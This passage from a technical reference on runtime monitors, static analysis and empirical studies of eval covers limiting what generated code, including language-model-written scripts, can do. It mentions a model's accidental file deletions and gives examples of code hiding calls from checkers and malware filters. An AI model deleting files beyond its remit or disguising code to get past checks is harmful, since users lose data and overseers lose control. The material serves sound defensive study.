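`M` is also probably very large, because a language model normally gives some probability, however small, to every possible next token (the word or piece of a word that it adds to the text). Unless the software that chooses among the tokens discards the unlikely ones, `M` includes every program up to the length limit. Discarding them makes `M` smaller, but the programs that remain depend on the text the model receives, which may include web pages and files written by strangers. The accidental deletions by GPT-5.6 show that `M` can contain harmful programs even when nobody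 attacks the model.

The other main premise is that the guarantee must hold for every program and all data. Many users would settle for a low failure rate, and for them it matters a lot that most programs in `M` are very unlikely. But small risks add up over many runs. For example, if one script in 10,000 made a forbidden deletion and failures were independent, the chance of at least one such deletion in 10,000 scripts would be about 63%. That may be acceptable for files with a backup, but not for the only copy of a thesis. The estimate is less reliable if an attacker can influence the model's input, because they can look for an input that causes a failure and use it repeatedly. Without the demand for a guarantee, the choice between checking text and limiting effects depends on measured error rates and the harm each error does.

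The guarded function depends on two more assumptions. The first is that U can recognise a forbidden act when a program requests it. This is easy for a path outside the build directory, but not for a policy such as "Delete only files that the user no longer wants", because the request does not show whether the user still wants the file. Hamlen gives the example of an investment program that needs only to sell stocks at a gain. To allow exactly that behaviour, a mechanism would have to predict the stock market. Policy writers therefore often have to replace the rule they want with one that a mechanism can apply.

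Finally, every action must go through U. If the harness runs new code with `exec` in its own Python process, that code can import `os` and call `os.remove` directly, or replace the `delete` function with a different one. The path check then guarantees nothing. The operating system therefore usually has to serve as U, because the process cannot rewrite it in this way.

### What a monitor can enforce

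The guarded `delete` function is a small monitor. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only follow the steps of a run and stop the program before a violation. Whether a run satisfies such a policy must depend on that run alone. Once part of a run has violated the policy, no later step can make the run acceptable. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps.

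Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, usually described informally as requiring that nothing bad ever happens. "Never delete a file outside the build directory" is a safety property because a single such deletion permanently violates it.

"Eventually finishes" is not a safety property. However long a program has been running, it might still finish at the next step, so it never reaches a point where it has broken the policy. A harness can stop every script after ten minutes, but that enforces a stricter policy, "finishes within ten minutes", and cuts off a script that would have finished in eleven.

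A monitor cannot tell from a single run whether a program leaks a secret, because that depends on how the program's behaviour would change if the secret were different. Schneider explains that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy that implies there are none. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it stops the program at any attempt to send. This also blocks a program that reads a public file and then sends a harmless greeting.

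Such a rule works only if the monitor receives every event that matters. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition of sending must include them all. The same applies to losing files. A monitor that recognises every deletion, not only the `rm` command, still misses a script that overwrites the thesis with an empty file.

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism's inability to observe the critical event from a lack of computing power, because people often confuse the two. When one mechanism has too little computing power, another may succeed, but when the critical event is unobservable, no choice of mechanism will help until somebody makes it observable.

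A monitor must also have enough control over the program to stop it, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider gives an unexpected example of insufficient control, a rule that no user may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It could enforce a rule that counted the program's steps instead, because no more steps occur once the program stops.

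A program that satisfies a safety property still satisfies it after some of its possible runs are removed. Several monitors can therefore watch the same program and together enforce all their policies. One team can build the limits on files and another the limits on the network, without either having to understand the other's rules.

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting compared

Hamlen and colleagues compare monitors, static analysis, and rewriting, which changes a program before it runs. They ask which policies each method can enforce exactly, meaning that it stops every violation without hindering programs that comply.

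Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies. This follows almost directly from the definition of a static mechanism, which must accept or reject every program correctly in finite time.

The policies that monitors can enforce all belong to a larger class, the co-recursively enumerable policies. For such a policy, some procedure can identify, in finite time, any program that can break it, but the procedure may run forever on a program that complies. The procedure can search through longer and longer beginnings of the program's possible runs until it reaches a point where one breaks the policy, so it never stops if no run does.

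In the paper's main example, cells 0 to 511 of the work tape represent the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. The policy forbids programs to write to these cells. Deciding in advance whether a program will ever do so is as hard as the halting problem, so no static analysis can enforce the policy exactly. A monitor can enforce it by letting the program run and intervening only if it is about to write to one of the cells. This doesn't require determining whether the program could write to them on some other input. Static analysis also cannot exactly enforce the rule against deleting files outside the build directory, but a monitor can.

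A monitor can also enforce any decidable policy by performing the whole static analysis as soon as the program has loaded. Static analysis can still be the better choice, because it does not slow the program down and it finds a problem before the program has done anything. A monitor may detect a violation late in a run and leave somebody to undo half-finished work.

The comparison assumes that both methods have the same information about the program, but with generated code they do not. In the paper's model, reading a symbol of input is always an observable event, so a monitor receives new code as the program reads it. Real monitors may receive much less, but to enforce the rule on deletions they need only the path in each request.

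Rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. The rewritten program must always comply, and if the original already complied, the new version must behave equivalently. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a directory containing a file whose existence should remain secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. To enforce this, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which is harder than any question in the class that limits monitors. A rewriter can change the program to omit the file from its directory listings, without determining whether the program would have reacted to the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

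| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The answers for rewriting depend on what counts as equivalent behaviour. In the last row, two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs.

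A rewriter that edits only the original text also misses code that the program generates later, unless it adds a step that rewrites new code before that code runs. In the interpreter model, the builder of U could instead leave the secret file out of the listings that U returns. No program that gets its listings through U would then find the file's name in them, no matter when the program was written.

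Hamlen and colleagues also show in the 2006 paper that Schneider's conditions, even with the added requirement that a monitor can compute its decisions, give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, because a monitor must also be able to intervene in time. Together, these requirements had seemed to describe exactly what monitors can enforce. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program, cannot take it back, and lends it to another program when the first reports that it has finished. The policy is that no program uses the resource after making this report. A monitor can detect a later use, but by then two programs have the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the report, whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is equivalent to solving the halting problem. A harness faces a similar difficulty if a script reports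 that it has finished while a background process it started is still changing files.

A monitor that can do more than stop a program can also enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study "edit automata", monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back the steps of a transaction until it is complete and valid, which enforces some policies that are not safety properties. The monitor cannot hold back an email if the program needs the reply to continue.

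## How programmers use eval: the large measurement studies

A string passed to `eval` could contain any program, but the strings that programmers evaluate in practice may be far less varied. Researchers have studied this by recording millions of calls to `eval` while ordinary software ran, and by searching source code for such calls. People wrote the programs and templates that generated the strings in these studies.

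### An instrumented browser and 10,000 websites

When Richards and colleagues published their study of JavaScript in 2011, some research on the language ignored `eval`, and some assumed that programmers used it mainly for harmless jobs such as reading data. To check how programmers used it, the team altered WebKit, the engine behind the Safari browser, to log what each page's JavaScript did and save every string the page evaluated. The altered engine also tagged strings with their origin and kept the tags when a program split or joined strings.

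The team made three sets of recordings between 3 and 13 March 2011, using a ranking of the most popular websites:

| Data set | Sites | What happened in each session | Sites using `eval` | Calls | Size of strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Top 100 | A person used the site for one to five minutes | 82% | 7,078 | 8.2 MB |
| Page load | Top 10,000 | The browser loaded the page and ran it for 30 seconds | 50% | 158,994 | 99.3 MB |
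| Random | Top 10,000 | A script also clicked on the page, up to 30 times | 52% | 384,286 | 229.6 MB |

In total, the browser recorded 550,358 calls and 337 MB of strings. These figures describe the web of 2011. Goel and colleagues, who later studied R in a similar way, point out that JavaScript use has probably changed since then and that the recordings did not cover Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. In 2011, programmers often used `eval` to read JSON, a text format for data, and JavaScript had only recently gained a dedicated function for this, `JSON.parse`.

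The 82% applies only to the top 100 sites, although Goel and colleagues attribute it to all 10,000. The figure of about half for the larger group is uncertain, because in a separate comparison of ways to run new code, Richards and colleagues report direct calls to `eval` on only 23% of sites in the page-load set and 31% in the random set. Indirect calls appeared on fewer than 2% of these sites, too few to explain the difference.

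The amount of `eval` recorded also depended on how much the browser interacted with each page, because some calls run only after a user action. Among sites that called `eval`, an average session reached 1.7 call sites when the browser only loaded the page and 4.0 when the script also clicked on page elements.

### What the JavaScript strings contained

About two thirds of the strings in the interactive set were under 64 bytes, as were at least 80% in the other two sets. A typical string performed about four operations, such as reading a property or calling a function, but the longest-running one performed 1.4 million.

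Richards and colleagues sorted the strings with simple tests of their text. JSON data, either alone or as part of an assignment or function call, accounted for 37% of strings in the interactive set and 22% in the random set. Strings that just read a variable or a property made up 8% of the interactive strings and about a quarter of the others. Only 2% of strings contained whole libraries, but between 9% and 22% of sites loaded a library this way. Other patterns included assignments, type tests, simple function calls and empty strings. Between 18% and 33% of strings fitted no pattern, and the researchers found nothing in common among the examples they looked at.

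They also recorded which variables the evaluated code used. In every data set, 7% to 8% of the calls changed global state, which any other code on the page might depend on, and between 38% and 61% read it. An analyser that assumed `eval` had no effect would have been wrong about each of the roughly 40,000 calls that changed global state.

These categories describe effects on the program's own data, and they can miss effects elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a string that sets the address of an image:

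```js
eval("img1.src='http://c.statcounter.com/t.php?ip_address=xx';")
```

Within JavaScript, this changes one property of one object. But the browser then requests the new address, which sends the data in it to another company's server. A user worried about private data would care more about that request than about the changed property.

The origins of the strings look more encouraging for static analysis. Of the 7,078 strings in the interactive set, more than 3,000 consisted of constants that the program had joined together, and about 600 were single constants. A German news site, heute.de, used code like this to find out which version of the Flash plug-in a visitor had:

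```js
for (let i = 2; i <= 10; i++) {
  if (eval("flash" + i + "Installed")) actualVersion = i;
}
```

The page had already stored true or false in each of the variables `flash2Installed`, `flash3Installed` and so on. The browser recorded nine `eval` calls with 136 bytes of text in total, exactly the combined length of the nine names the loop can produce. An analyser could work out all nine names from the source.

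However, a string that counts as a constant may still be unavailable before the program runs. Google's site fetched much of its JSON by adding a script to the page that contained the JSON as a quoted string. The researchers' browser classed this string as a constant because it appeared in the text of a script, but the script arrived from Google's servers after the page had started. The share of constants therefore overstates how much an analyser could have read in advance. In the two larger data sets, strings from the page itself or from the browser's built-in functions were about as common as constants.

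Individual call sites were very regular. Of 27,952 call sites, only 399 (1.4%) received strings in more than one category. One site evaluated `window.location` once and a function call another time, apparently because many parts of a library shared a single `eval`. The 1.4% figure is low partly because a call site that ran only once could not show variety. A site that always received strings in the "other" category would presumably count as regular too, although its strings might have nothing in common.

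### Could programmers have avoided `eval`?

Richards and colleagues judged that most uses of `eval` were unnecessary. The heute.de loop is an extreme case, since the page already had the version number and could have copied it into `actualVersion`. More often, `JSON.parse(text)` could have replaced `eval` for reading data, or `window[name]` for looking up a global variable.

The paper's main figure for replaceable strings is 76%, which counts every category except libraries, function calls and strings that fitted no pattern. This figure comes only from the interactive set, which contains 1.3% of the recorded calls. That set covers the most popular sites and the most realistic use of them, so it may describe a visitor's experience better than the larger sets do, but it does not represent the 10,000 sites as a whole.

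Local variables also make `eval` harder to replace. The simplest replacements work because JavaScript exposes global variables as properties of the `window` object, but it has no equivalent for variables inside a function. Local variables were used in 41% of the strings in the interactive set and about a quarter of those in the other sets. A programmer could first move these variables into an object, but that requires changing more of the program. The researchers write that they had hoped to show that other features could replace `eval`, but that their data did not support this conclusion.

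Removing `eval` would also have left most run-time code in place. Calls to `eval` were clearly outnumbered by the other ways a page could run new code, such as the `Function` constructor and scripts that add more scripts. Ask.com, a search engine, loaded 2.22 MB of distinct code, of which 1.39 MB came through `eval` or an equivalent, but only 3.77 KB through `eval` itself. Much of the rest came from advertising companies, whose scripts loaded further scripts. The owner of such a site can rewrite every `eval` and still not know what code the page will run.

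### Forty-nine million calls in R

Goel and colleagues asked whether the JavaScript results would hold for R, a statistical language where evaluated code can reach almost any variable. They extracted 240,327 runnable scripts from the tests, examples and tutorials of 15,401 packages on CRAN, the main public archive of R code. They then ran the scripts in a modified R interpreter, which recorded 49,296,059 calls to `eval`.

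The source code of 22.6% of the packages contained at least one call to `eval`. The researchers left out the base libraries that come with R, because these call `eval` in practically every R program. They also examined 7,931 scripts from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and found only 74 calls to `eval` in 665,000 lines. Ordinary R users seldom call `eval` themselves, but they depend on it whenever they use the language or its packages.

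The total of 49 million calls is a poor measure of how programmers use eval. Just under half of the calls (24,485,531) came from the plotting package ggplot2, and nearly all of those came from one call site that looks up a single variable. Morandat and colleagues had the same problem in a smaller study of R in 2012, where one base function accounted for more than half the calls. Counting call sites is better because a line of code that runs many times counts only once.

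Even so, the package authors' tests and examples reached only 17,613 of the 38,619 call sites. That is about 46%, although the paper reports 52.9%.

Programmers used `eval` in R for different reasons than in JavaScript. At 44.9% of the call sites that ran, the evaluated code was an expression that R had captured before computing its value. Capturing expressions allows a package for handling tables to accept `flights[carrier == "DL"]` and treat `carrier` as a column name rather than an ordinary variable. Other languages often provide macros, which rewrite code before it runs, for similar purposes.

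At 23.5% of the call sites, the code came from a string. One package for drawing random numbers lets its user describe a curve in text:

```r
p <- function(x) eval(parse(text = formula))
```

The package is designed to take a formula such as `exp(-x^2/2)`, but this line would also run a string that deleted a file. People who want random numbers type formulas, so a record of its use would contain only formulas.

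To measure how regular the calls were, Goel and colleagues reduced each expression to a "shape" by replacing details with general symbols. For example, `y + 1` becomes a variable, and `seq_len(iters)` becomes a function applied to a variable. At 87.6% of call sites, every recorded expression had the same shape. But this process removes most function names, so `unlink(path)`, which deletes a file in R, would have the same shape as `seq_len(iters)`, which makes a sequence of numbers. Correctly predicting the shape therefore would not always distinguish a calculation from a file deletion.

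The side effects of the evaluated code were fairly concentrated. After removing the effects of test frameworks and of R's own internal workings, the researchers counted about 7.9 million changes to variables:

| Change | Events | Call sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an existing variable a new value | 5,155,985 | 1,372 |
| Created a variable | 2,458,727 | 1,700 |
| Removed a variable | 243,260 | 104 |

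Some call sites made more than one kind of change. The changes came from about 2.5 million calls (5% of all calls) at 2,418 call sites (14% of those that ran). Just 43 functions caused 90% of the changes. Only 62 call sites changed what a function's name referred to, the kind of change that interferes most with static analysis.

These counts cover variables, not files or network connections. One of the paper's sample expressions, `{write(iris,tf);file.size(tf)}`, writes a data set to a file and then measures the file's size. An expression could also delete a user's files without adding to the counts in the table.

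In *On the Anatomy of Real-World R Code for Static Analysis*, Sihler, Pietzschmann and colleagues (2024) counted features in the text of 19,450 CRAN packages and 4,230 scripts that researchers had published with their papers, without running the code. Direct calls to `eval` appeared in 3.4% of the package files and 1.1% of the research scripts. The 3.4% is compatible with Goel's 22.6% of packages, because a package usually contains many files and a call in any one of them is enough for the package to be counted.

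Sihler and colleagues also looked for more alarming uses of R, such as redefining an operator. They found no redefinitions of R's built-in operators in the research scripts and only a few in the packages. The most common was the colon, which packages redefined six times. Programs like the earlier example, in which a file turns `+` into multiplication, are therefore rare. But a search of source text cannot find a redefinition inside a string that a program builds as it runs. Sihler and colleagues recommend that analysis tools at least detect `eval`, so that the tools can fall back on pessimistic assumptions when it appears.

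### Reflection in Java and dynamic features in Python

Java programs mostly choose among existing classes and methods at run time, so an analyser has less to discover than it does with an arbitrary string passed to eval. In *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017) investigated whether existing analysers could handle reflection. They reviewed the literature to find out what the analysers assume and where their designers say they fail, then searched the source code of real projects for patterns that break those assumptions.

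They concluded that analysers could not ignore reflection in 78% of the projects. Slides about the study from SWAT, the researchers' group, list 461 open-source projects in one place and 462 in another. The slides put the impact of the analysers' known limitations at 4% to 54%, depending on the limitation. Difficult patterns included loops over collections of methods and "dynamic proxies", objects whose classes Java creates while the program runs.

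Because the 78% comes from source text, it includes code that may seldom or never run, as well as code that tests would have missed. This makes it useful to people who build analysers and need to know what code their tools will encounter. Goel and colleagues cite the example of DaCapo, a standard collection of Java programs for testing performance. Its launcher loads each program dynamically and calls it through reflection, which caused static tools to produce incorrect call graphs.

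The evidence on Python comes from much smaller samples. Holkner and Harland (2009), in *Evaluating the dynamic behaviour of Python applications*, measured 24 finished open-source programs, including arcade games and desktop applications. Most dynamic activity occurred during startup, but Holkner and Harland could not entirely discount later activity. Analysing a program after startup would probably reveal more about it, though the analyser would still need to handle later changes. Goel and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues that found few uses of `eval` in 17 Python programs.

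*DyPyBench* (2024) gives researchers a larger base for measuring Python. It assembles 50 projects with 29,511 ready-to-run test cases, and one of its uses is to compare the calls a static analyser predicts with those that occur. The tests execute 558,000 of the projects' 681,000 lines, so even in a collection designed for this purpose, recording every run would provide no information about the remaining 18%.

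### Programs that use `eval` to hide code

In most of the recorded programs, `eval` obscured the code by accident. Some programmers have used it to get past a static check on purpose. CRAN tests each package before accepting it, and part of the test searches for functions that packages should not call. One of these is `unlockBinding`, which lets a program change variables that R has locked. Goel and colleagues found a package that places the call inside a string:

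```r
eval(parse(text = paste0('unlockBinding("s", env)')))
```

The package's author was apparently trying to update a variable, not to harm anyone. A rule about what code may contain had given an ordinary programmer a reason to write the update differently. A better checker could also catch this example, since the whole string is in the source.

Attackers have stronger reasons to use `eval`. According to Goel and colleagues, Arceri and Mastroeni (2021) found that 53% of the JavaScript malware they studied used it to disguise attack code or to carry out attacks. But `eval` would not have been a reliable warning sign, because nearly half of the malware didn't use it and 82% of the most popular websites had used it in 2011. The samples are too different to compare the rates directly, but a filter that blocked every page with `eval` would have blocked many legitimate ones.

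More specific signs of malicious code can also mislead. Richards and colleagues describe attackers who split `<script>` into `<scr` and `ipt>` so that a malware filter will not recognise it. The study's recordings from Ask.com, a well-known search engine, contain advertising code that splits the word in the same place, so a filter looking for that trick would have flagged the site.

### Why a harmless record is not a guarantee

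Studies that record program runs give a lower bound on what programs can do. If a recording shows a website calling `eval`, the site certainly can call it, but a site that made no calls in 30 seconds may still call it later. The percentages in these studies are not lower bounds, because recording more pages could raise or lower them. For example, 7% to 8% of the recorded JavaScript `eval` calls changed global state, but additional calls might be more or less intrusive than those in the sample.

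A study's sample can support inferences about the calls it did not record, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose somebody inspected all 7,078 strings in the interactive set and found none that did harm, and suppose every call was an independent draw from the same unchanging mix. If one call in 2,400 were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no harmful strings.

The recorded calls were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent calls would be. The 24 million calls from ggplot2 came from one line of code, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the other 38,618 call sites. The mix of calls can also change if an attacker chooses the input or a language model writes the code.

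For many purposes none of this matters. A compiler, for example, can assume that a call site will keep receiving the same kind of expression, check the assumption each time and fall back on slower code when it fails. A wrong guess then only slows the program a little, whereas guessing wrong about a deletion can destroy the file.

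## Predicting generated code before the program starts

If most evaluated strings follow a few patterns, an analyser might be able to predict them before the program runs. Researchers have tried to work out the possible strings from the source text, to replace `eval` with ordinary code, and to record trial runs and analyse the code that appeared in them. Many working analysers do none of this and leave unknown code out of their results.

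### Describing the possible strings

String analysis computes a description of every string that an expression can produce. Suppose a JavaScript program contains these lines:

```js
let x = wide ? "width" : "height";
eval("foo." + x);
```

The first line sets `x` to `width` or `height`, depending on the value of `wide`. An analyser can follow both possibilities and describe the evaluated string with a grammar, a set of rules for building strings:

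```text
S → "foo." X
X → "width" | "height"
```

The grammar defines the evaluated string S as `foo.` followed by X, where X is either `width` or `height`. The analyser can therefore treat the call as a choice between reading `foo.width` and reading `foo.height`.

A plain list would work just as well here, but not when a loop builds the string:

```js
let s = "total";
while (more()) s = s + " + 1";
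eval(s);
```

The loop may run any number of times, so the number of possible strings is unlimited, but the single rule `S → "total" | S " + 1"` describes them all. If `total` is a number, evaluating any of them reads it and adds ones to its value. None of them assigns to a variable, so the analyser can keep everything it knows about the program's variables.

A grammar must include every string the program can produce, but it may include others. *Planet Dynamic* (Vitek, 2012) shows a version of the Flash-detection loop in which the counter runs from 2 up to a variable, `maxVersion`. An analyser that cannot work out the value of `maxVersion` has to allow for `flash99Installed` and infinitely many similar names. It can still establish that the call only reads a variable, but not which one.

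Goel and colleagues cite 2003 work by Christensen and colleagues as a way to recover some of the precision lost at an `eval`, but add that little can be done if the string comes from outside the program. Vitek lists outside sources such as server replies, cookies and text typed into a form. For a string taken from a cookie, the only safe grammar is "any string", even if the analyser has followed every operation on it correctly. A single unrestricted part of a string is enough to cause this problem. If `x` in the first example came from a form, the evaluated string would still begin with `foo.`, but it could be `foo.width; sendPassword()`.

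Many of the strings that real programs evaluate as code come from within the program itself. According to a page that Vitek reproduces, 85% of the strings in the simpler categories, such as reads, assignments and function calls, were constants or joined constants in the random set of the JavaScript study. This figure is closer to an upper limit on what an analyser could predict than to a success rate, because the analyser must also trace how the constants reach the call.

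String analysis can also see through some disguises. Vitek's slides reproduce the code of a worm that spread on the social network MySpace, and it includes this call:

```js
eval('document.body.inne' + 'rHTML')
```

The split was presumably meant to get past a filter that searched for `innerHTML`. Both halves are constants, so an analyser can join them. It could not do so if the worm fetched the second half from a server.

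### From possible strings to possible effects

To predict what generated code will do, the analyser must describe the strings and work out the effects of running them. According to Goel and colleagues, Arceri and Mastroeni's method first approximates the argument of `eval`, then analyses how the interpreter could behave when it runs the resulting code. The method uses abstract interpretation, which follows a program using descriptions of values, as the analyser in this reference's first example did.

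A short Python program shows how the two steps fit together:

```python
exec("m = " + str(len(name) + 1))
print(100 / m)
```

The length of `name` is at least 0, so the number in the string is at least 1. Suppose the analyser uses a sound but imprecise grammar that describes the string as `m = ` followed by one or more digits. Code of this form sets `m` to a whole number that may be zero, so the analyser falsely warns that the second line may divide by zero. A more precise grammar, also sound, would require the first digit to be nonzero, and the analyser could then conclude that `m` is at least 1.

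If the first line were `exec("m = " + name)`, no grammar would help. The same problem limits the method's use against malware, which Arceri and Mastroeni studied. If an attacker encrypts the code and sends the key from a server after the program starts, the analyser can conclude only that the code could be any string.

### Replacing `eval` with ordinary code

If an `eval` call is removed, later analysers don't have to predict what it will run. But to replace `eval("foo." + x)`, a tool must first determine what `x` can contain, which requires analysing a program that may contain many other `eval` calls.

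*Remedying the Eval that Men Do* (Jensen, Jonsson and Møller, 2012) describes a dataflow analyser, which follows values through a program, that replaces `eval` calls with equivalent code during the analysis. If the analyser reaches `eval("foo." + x)` and has established that `x` always contains a simple property name, it can replace the call with `foo[x]` and continue. The condition on `x` is necessary because if `x` were `size.width`, the original would read the `width` of `foo.size`, whereas `foo[x]` would look for a single property called `size.width`.

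The transformation is sound, so it must stop when it cannot establish such a condition. Jensen and colleagues tested it on a small collection of patterns from popular websites, and it eliminated many nontrivial uses of `eval`. The method can therefore handle some common patterns, but the collection is too small to show how much of the web it would cover.

Meawad, Richards and colleagues (2012), in *Eval begone!*, take the strings from observation. Their tool, Evalorizer, records the strings that reach each call site on a website and suggests a replacement, which the University of Waterloo's *Dynamics of JavaScript* page describes as a patch. Vitek gives this example:

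```js
function getDimension(x) {
  d = eval("window." + x);
}
getDimension("width");
getDimension("height");
```

After recording `window.width` and `window.height`, the tool can choose between two kinds of replacement:

```js
d = (x == "width" ? window.width : window.height);
d = window[x];
```

Both lines are correct for the two recorded strings. If a later call passes `depth`, the first line returns the height without warning, while the second reads `window.depth`, as the original would. Vitek lists similar generalisations for numbers, JSON data and function arguments. For example, `eval('foo(1, 2)')` becomes a direct call to `foo` with two values that the program converts to numbers.

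Replacing `eval` can make a program safer even when the prediction behind the replacement is wrong. Suppose an attacker passes `width; sendPassword()` to `getDimension`. The original function runs both statements. The version with `window[x]` can only look up a property, so it finds none with that name and runs nothing. A replacement that fell back to `eval` for unfamiliar strings would still run the attacker's code.

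Another approach keeps run-time code but gives it more structure. Lester and colleagues, in *Information flow analysis for a dynamically typed language with staged metaprogramming*, automatically turn programs that use `eval` on strings into equivalent programs that build code from templates. Each template has marked holes that only a complete piece of code can fill, so the analyser can always identify where the fixed part ends. They proved their analysis correct for a small, idealised language that shares several features with JavaScript, and tested it on a number of examples. If a hole accepts any code, the analyser still cannot determine anything about that part.

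### What the 97% figure measures

Goel and colleagues write that Meawad's team could predict the "shape" of future `eval` calls with 97% accuracy after observing several calls. The abstract of *Eval begone!* instead reports a success rate of over 97% on logs from the top 100 websites, under an "open world" assumption that `eval` may receive strings that are not in the logs.

Vitek's slides give the exact figure as 97.11% and use it to answer whether a classifier, the rule the tool learns for one call site, is stable once created. The team built classifiers from some of the recorded strings, then tested them on strings it had left out. The "future" calls therefore came from the same set of recordings, not from a later version of a website or a visitor trying to cause harm.

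The test included call sites with only two strings, where the tool had to learn from one example. Vitek reports in another set of slides, *Planet Dynamic or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Reflection*, that with three or more training strings, 95% of call sites had no mispredictions. The 95% figure is more useful to a programmer who wants to replace a line of code. If the 97.11% counts strings, as the separate chart of affected call sites suggests, a few call sites with many similar strings could account for much of it.

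Neither figure measures the share of `eval` calls that the tool removed from working websites. The team reports rewriting one real site. The figures are a good reason for programmers to try a replacement, but a record of past calls can't guarantee what the next call will do.

### Recording a run and analysing what it loaded

An analyst can run a Java program, save the code that appears at run time, and then analyse the program together with the saved code. Eric Bodden (2010) announced TamiFlex, a set of tools for this, in *Taming Reflection*. One component logs every reflective call during a run and collects every class the program loads, including those it generates. Soot, a static analysis framework, then reads the log. Where the source calls a method whose name is unknown, Soot uses the log to find the method that the program actually called and adds the missing connection to its call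 graph.

Bodden's team tried this on a release of DaCapo, the benchmark collection that other tools had analyzed incorrectly. They report that the combination produced sound call graphs and that recording usually slowed the programs by less than 10%.

"Sound" needs a qualification here. Suppose a program takes the name of a class from a settings file:

```java
Class c = Class.forName(settings.get("writer"));
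```

During the recorded run, the setting is `CsvWriter`, so the call graph includes that class. If a user later changes the setting to `XmlWriter`, the program runs code that the analyser did not process. The call graph covers everything that happened in the recorded runs but omits other things the program can do.

Bodden reports that the logs depend little on the program's input, so for DaCapo the difference may be small. But benchmarks are a favourable test, because people run them repeatedly on standard inputs.

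An analyst could make the program check each reflective call in later runs against the log and stop if the call is missing. The results would then hold for every run that continued. However, the guarantee would depend on a run-time check, not on prediction alone, and some harmless runs would stop because they made unrecorded calls.

### Leaving unknown code out of the analysis

Livshits and colleagues introduced the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers all behaviours of most language features but deliberately omits some behaviours of a few features that experts know to be difficult. Their examples of such features are reflection in Java, some uses of pointers in C, and `eval` in JavaScript. They distinguish a soundy analysis from one that takes arbitrary shortcuts because its omissions are specific and well identified.

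Their manifesto defends this practice but criticises how researchers report it. They complain that papers mention omissions only in passing or not at all, so a casual reader may conclude that an analysis is sound. Calling an analysis sound except for `eval` does not help, they argue, if nearly every real program uses `eval`. They want researchers to explain what the omissions imply, measure their effect on the programs under study, and compare the results with what those programs do when they run.

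Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, made such a comparison for modern web applications. They built a static call graph for each application, ran the application with extra code that recorded every call, and looked for recorded calls that were missing from the graph. For each one, they traced the called function from its creation to the call and found the step that the analyser had failed to follow. The method can be seen in a shortened version of their example:

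```js
let obj = { MyName: f1, MyPhone: f2 };
obj.MyName();
obj["My" + "Phone"]();
```

The analyser they studied connects the second line to `f1` but misses the call to `f2` in the third line because the program computes the property's name. The program generates no new code here, and the text of `f2` is in the source.

The researchers were surprised to find that a large cause of missing calls was the analyser's lack of descriptions for many functions built into JavaScript. Adding these descriptions raised recall, the share of real calls that the graph contains, by up to 5 percentage points. Computed property names like the one in the example then accounted for 70% of the calls still missed. The applications computed these names in many ways, with no dominant pattern, so a special rule for one pattern would recover few of the missing calls. The study counts only calls that occurred in the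 recorded runs.

These results suggest that an analyser may still fail to follow a line of code after its `eval` is replaced. Evalorizer can replace `eval` with `window[x]`, which is a property access with a computed name, the feature that caused most of the misses. The replacement still improves the program, because the line can now reach only properties that exist.

A learned classifier or a language model could guess the likely targets of such calls and add them to the graph. That would help a bug finder, but the graph would still not be guaranteed to include every target.

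Goel and colleagues object to ignoring `eval` as too optimistic. They accept that the JavaScript evidence supported the soundy approach, but consider `eval` arguably more dangerous in R. An analyser that ignored `eval` would have been right about variables at most of the R call sites they recorded, but it could not have distinguished these from the sites where evaluated code changed something.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Goel's study is the kind of measurement the manifesto calls for. The objection matters most to someone who needs a guarantee.

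### Claiming only what unknown code cannot change

Defensive analysis, the method developed by Smaragdakis and Kastrinis, avoids both the optimism of ignoring unknown code and the assumption that it ruins everything. Researchers usually prove that an analysis is sound for programs that avoid certain features. Excluding reflection alone would rule out most of the Java projects that Landman and colleagues surveyed, so Smaragdakis and Kastrinis attach the restriction to the results instead. In simplified form, the two kinds of guarantee are:

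```text
Usual:      for every permitted program P and every permitted run e,
            Analysis(P) covers e

Defensive:  for every program P and every run e,
            Analysis(P) covers e at the points in Claim(P)
```

`Claim(P)` is the set of places in the program for which the analyser commits itself to an answer. The analyser computes this set, so users can see how much of their program the guarantee covers. Take three lines of Java:

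```java
y.fld = new A();
z.otherFld = new B();
x = y.fld;
```

The second line changes a different field, so `x` must refer to the new `A` object, provided no other thread can interfere. If the second line were a reflective call that passed `y` to an unknown method, that method could overwrite `y.fld`. The analyser would then give no answer for `x`.

The analysis records "no answer" as an empty list of possible objects, which is how every list starts. This saves time, because a conventional analysis may build a long list before detecting that unknown code could make it incomplete. In the paper's experiments, the analysis could not follow values across method calls in large programs without this saving.

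The guaranteed answers cover a substantial share of the variables in real Java programs, but they concern only the part of the program that unknown code cannot affect. The analyser cannot determine whether the unknown method deletes a file, so it cannot guarantee that the program complies with a policy against deletions.

### When a language model writes the text

A harness that lets a model write `clean.py` might contain these lines:

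```python
text = model(request)
with open("clean.py", "w") as f:
    f.write(text)
subprocess.run(["python", "clean.py"])
```

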